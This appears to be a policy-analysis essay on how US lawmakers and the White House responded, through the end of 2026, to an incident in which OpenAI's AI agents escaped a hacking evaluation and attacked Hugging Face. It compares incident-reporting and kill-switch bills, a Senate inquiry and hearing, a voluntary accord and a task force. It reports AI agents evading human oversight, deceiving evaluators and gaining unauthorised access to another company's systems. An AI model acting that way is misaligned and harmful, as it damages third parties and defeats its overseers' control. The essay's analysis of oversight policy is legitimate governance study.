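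## What the July 2026 incident shows about warnings and events

Campaigns for AI rules usually run for months or years, so their effects are hard to separate from those of news and elections. The Hugging Face incident makes this easier because it has a clear date. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its own agents had carried out the attack. Anything officials wrote before the announcement cannot have been a response to it, though they could later use the incident to promote what they had written.

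### Before OpenAI's disclosure

The federal government was already moving towards oversight of the most capable models. In May, more than 60 of President Trump's allies asked him to require government testing and approval before companies released advanced AI systems, according to the OECD's *Trump Allies Urge Mandatory Government Testing for Advanced AI Systems* (2026). But the order he signed on June 2 only asked companies to volunteer their models for review.

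The federal government's most forceful action that summer also came before the incident. In mid-June, Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The administration then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Anthropic could not screen out foreign users, so it withdrew both models from the public until the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. If the reports are right, one executive's private warning had a faster effect than any public campaign.

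Congress was working on broader rules. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* notes that its transparency rules were similar to those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so parts of METR's 2023 proposal had probably reached the federal draft through the states. In return, the draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Transformer doubted that it would pass, because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections and Republican leaders were sceptical of the bill.

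On June 25, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department if a model tried to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators or gain unauthorised access to systems. OpenAI's agents did all three within the next three weeks. The bill's list of reportable events also includes evidence that a model can automate AI research, the main concern in *AI 2027*.

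The heads of two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network, praised the bill in a press release from Rep. Moran's office. This shows that the groups had contact with the office, but no published draft shows who suggested the list. The list may not have come from forecasters, since AI companies had already reported some of this behaviour in their own tests.

### Two bills in two days

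Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. Work on both bills had begun before the disclosure. The posted draft of the Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, a week before OpenAI knew what its agents had done, and the FRONTIER Act contains the safety rules from the June draft.

Moran also sponsored the Kill Switch Act with the California Democrat Ted Lieu. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or stop them, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

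The sponsors used the incident to promote the bill, presenting it in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) as a response to both the Hugging Face attack and the June dispute over Anthropic's models. The press release also contains statements from five advocacy groups, none of which mentions Hugging Face. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question". The groups had probably decided to support the bill before they heard about the attack.

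The FRONTIER Act's sponsors relied on the incident even less. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) quotes six of them, and only Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentioned the incident.

### A kill switch that might not apply

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) may not cover the incident its sponsors cited, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test of their hacking ability. Lieu could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the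 bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI was still running the evaluation, so it would have a reasonable defence.

The bill also applies only to companies that offer a system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. An unreleased prototype with no customers led the attack. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out in 2026 and so earned nothing in 2025. A court might count the revenue from all of OpenAI's large models together, but the text could also mean revenue from one system at a time. Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill lets it update the definitions of the companies and systems covered, but not the definition of an incident.

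Even if the law had applied, a shutdown order would have come too late. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI did not find evidence of its agents' involvement until July 20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The bill's less prominent powers, which METR's investigators did not have, would have been more useful. Under the bill, Homeland Security could subpoena documents and testimony, and a company that received an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records.

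The testing exemption was already in the July 13 draft. It has a sensible purpose, since testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately and should not have to report every time they succeed. The sponsors had only two days to notice that the exemption might exclude the incident, which may explain why they did not change it before introducing the bill. The problem remained in late November, four months later. A committee could have amended the text, but the bill was still waiting in the House Homeland Security Committee.

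Congress also had the expertise to write a better exemption. Moran's own June bill exempts behaviour only if three conditions hold: an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour was its sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour did not indicate how the model would act once deployed. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, but not an attack on another company, so it would probably have had to report the incident under that bill. The advocacy groups that endorsed the Kill Switch Act did not mention the gap in their statements, though they may have noticed it and preferred to raise it privately. Outside groups that can explain why a definition will fail are particularly useful to legislators at this stage, and they can do this without forecasting anything.

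### From the letters to Hawley's inquiry

On July 30, fifteen people, mostly from advocacy and research groups, asked Trump to investigate the incident with the help of independent auditors. "We could not have asked for a clearer warning shot," they wrote in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They said they had expected such a moment and hoped an investigation would lead to clear rules building on the June order. Nobody from the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI, FRI or METR signed. The next day, in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), Public Citizen asked Congress to hold its own investigation.

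The White House had already said that Trump's technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Nothing public suggests that the letter led the White House to do more. House Democrats asked OpenAI for a briefing and for records of the attack.

Josh Hawley opened his Senate inquiry on September 9, 50 days after OpenAI's disclosure. He sent the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions and a long list of documents to produce by October 1. The attack alone was apparently not enough to make him act, since he could have written in July. In his letter he relied on two more recent developments.

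The first was the evidence that OpenAI and METR had published on August 26. Hawley cited METR's findings about how many agents took part and how they worked together (MeriTalk). He also complained that the outside investigators could not query the model behind 95% of the attack activity, and asked OpenAI why it had limited their access. The second was a series of warnings from Anthropic's staff. Jacob Coxon's resignation had gone viral the day before, and Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, had put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade above 10% (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Hawley repeated that figure to Altman (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*).

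Hawley's letter opening his inquiry is the strongest public evidence that METR's work influenced a member of Congress. It comes close to giving that work as a reason for the inquiry, because it uses METR's findings and asks about the limits on METR's access. But METR influenced him by investigating something that had already happened. Hawley also relied on a forecast, but it came from a company insider rather than from FRI, whose superforecasters were much less alarmed.

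OpenAI also used METR's report to answer questions from Congress. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led a request for information in August, and OpenAI replied partly by pointing to the work of METR and Redwood, according to a follow-up letter from Casar's office. A voluntary investigation can therefore help a company answer its critics as well as help a senator question the company.

### The hearing, the accord and the task force

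Altman declined Hawley's invitation to a Senate hearing on September 30. Three of the five witnesses came from outside research groups: Chris Painter of METR, Daniel Kokotajlo, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

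The hearing still ended without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Hawley pressed for liability, and several senators supported Painter's call for more public reporting of incidents. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if America did, but Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let rogue agents operate freely.

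The day before, Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. They also agreed to internal controls and independent assessments. The quoted wording closely fits the Hugging Face incident, but the accord sets no penalty for breaking the promise, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, replied that companies could decide to stop being morally bound.

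On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to recommend what the federal government should do about AI. It will also review how companies report AI incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). This review overlaps with the July coalition's request for reporting rules. Trump did not say what powers the task force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. The task force's reported tasks do not include investigating the Hugging Face attack.

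### Where the bills stand

By December 1, 2026, none of the three bills had become law. Moran's reporting bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June, and in July he was still its only sponsor, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Nothing suggests it has moved since. The Kill Switch Act was also still in committee. Eleven other bills based on the June draft, mostly about research and education, cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

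The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. After the midterms, Trahan proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal rules would. The original bill would have overridden them. Lau and colleagues report that she also wants broader incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not accepted the changes, and she may go ahead without him. The incident may have encouraged her call for broader reporting, but the Democrats' election victory better explains the concession to the states. Forecasters and AI company employees had already warned of the danger that the audits address, and Moran's June bill had covered it too, so nobody can tell whose warning persuaded her.

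| Federal step in 2026 | Written before July 21? | Refers to the incident? | Source of the wording | Force on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order on model review, June 2 | Yes | No | The White House, after industry objections | Voluntary |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 4 | Yes | No | Similar in part to state laws | None |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, June 25 | Yes | No | Not public | None unless passed |
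| AI Kill Switch Act, July 23 | Yes | In the press release | Not public | None unless passed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Mostly | In one sponsor's statement | The June draft | None unless passed |
| Coalition letter, July 30 | No | Yes | Advocacy groups | None |
| Hawley's inquiry, September 9 | No | Yes | Cites OpenAI's and METR's findings | A request for answers |
| White House accord, September 29 | Probably not | Only to hacking in general | Not public | Voluntary |
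| Senate hearing, September 30 | No | Yes | Senators and witnesses | None |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 4 | Probably not | Only to incidents in general | The White House | None announced |

### Event, preparation or announcement

The simplest explanation is that the attack itself moved policy. It certainly changed what Congress talked about. Without it, there would have been no inquiry into OpenAI's handling of the hack and probably no hearing on rogue agents. It also gave senators a concrete example, whereas earlier warnings about agents escaping human control had mostly relied on forecasts and laboratory tests.

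But the attack alone does not explain the timing. Most of the legislative text already existed, and Hawley acted only after METR's report and Coxon's resignation. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that lawmakers were responding to Coxon as well as to the attack. The report and the resignation drew on the incident's aftermath or on the wider alarm about AI, so persuasion and events are not competing explanations. Hawley needed METR's investigation of the incident to understand how serious it was.

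The second explanation is that legislators and advocates had already prepared the proposals, and the incident opened a policy window for them. This explanation fits the bills better. The dates on the drafts are strong evidence that the preparation came first. They do not prove that the incident led the sponsors to introduce the bills when they did, because the sponsors might have introduced them that week anyway. The advocacy groups' role is also unclear from the dates. The groups endorsed the bills, but nobody has published evidence that the groups wrote them.

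The third explanation is that Washington mostly made announcements. By December, the incident had led to letters, a hearing, a voluntary accord and a task force, but Congress and the White House had given companies no new legal duties in response. An advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, tried to use existing law instead. It sued OpenAI on September 29, alleging that the company had broken California's computer-access law, and asked the court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

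Up to December, the second explanation best accounts for what the bills contain, and the third for what they have achieved. Transformer identified a political obstacle in June, which was that Democrats did not want to help Republicans before an election, and this obstacle remained after the attack. However, four months is a short time for legislation. On most of the issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, policy had not changed even after two years, so the lack of a new law by December is only weak evidence that the window has closed.

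### What to expect from the next Congress

Bills that have not passed by January 3, 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu still hoped for a vote before then. In the new Congress he will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat, and Moran will help lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to advise colleagues quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

If the attack was the main cause of interest in AI policy, that interest should fade in 2027 unless there is another serious incident. Any new bills should focus on the latest failure. For example, a hack of a hospital would lead to a bill about hospitals. Steady progress on legislation during a year without a serious incident would count against this explanation.

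If preparation mattered more, the 2026 bills should return early, with much of the same text and many of the same sponsors. Legislators would also have time to correct the Kill Switch Act's testing exemption. Anyone could check whether preparation mattered by comparing a new law with the drafts of June and July 2026. A law written from scratch after another incident would suggest earlier preparation had mattered little.

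If the response was mostly announcements, 2027 should bring more hearings and pledges and the task force's report, but no new duties for AI companies. Democrats will control the committees, so they will be able to investigate more forcefully. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and a Democratic successor who took up his inquiry could seek subpoenas if OpenAI refused to answer. But Trump has rejected pre-emptive regulation and could veto any bill that imposed new duties.

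A new law would distinguish between the second and third explanations much better than another year without one. Suppose that someone considers them equally likely, and that Congress has a 50% chance of passing a binding AI safety law by the end of 2027 if preparation opened a real window, but only a 5% chance if the response was mostly announcement. (These figures are invented.) If Congress passes a law, the probability of the preparation explanation rises from 50% to

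50 / (50 + 5) = 91%.

If it does not, the probability falls to

50 / (50 + 95) = 34%.
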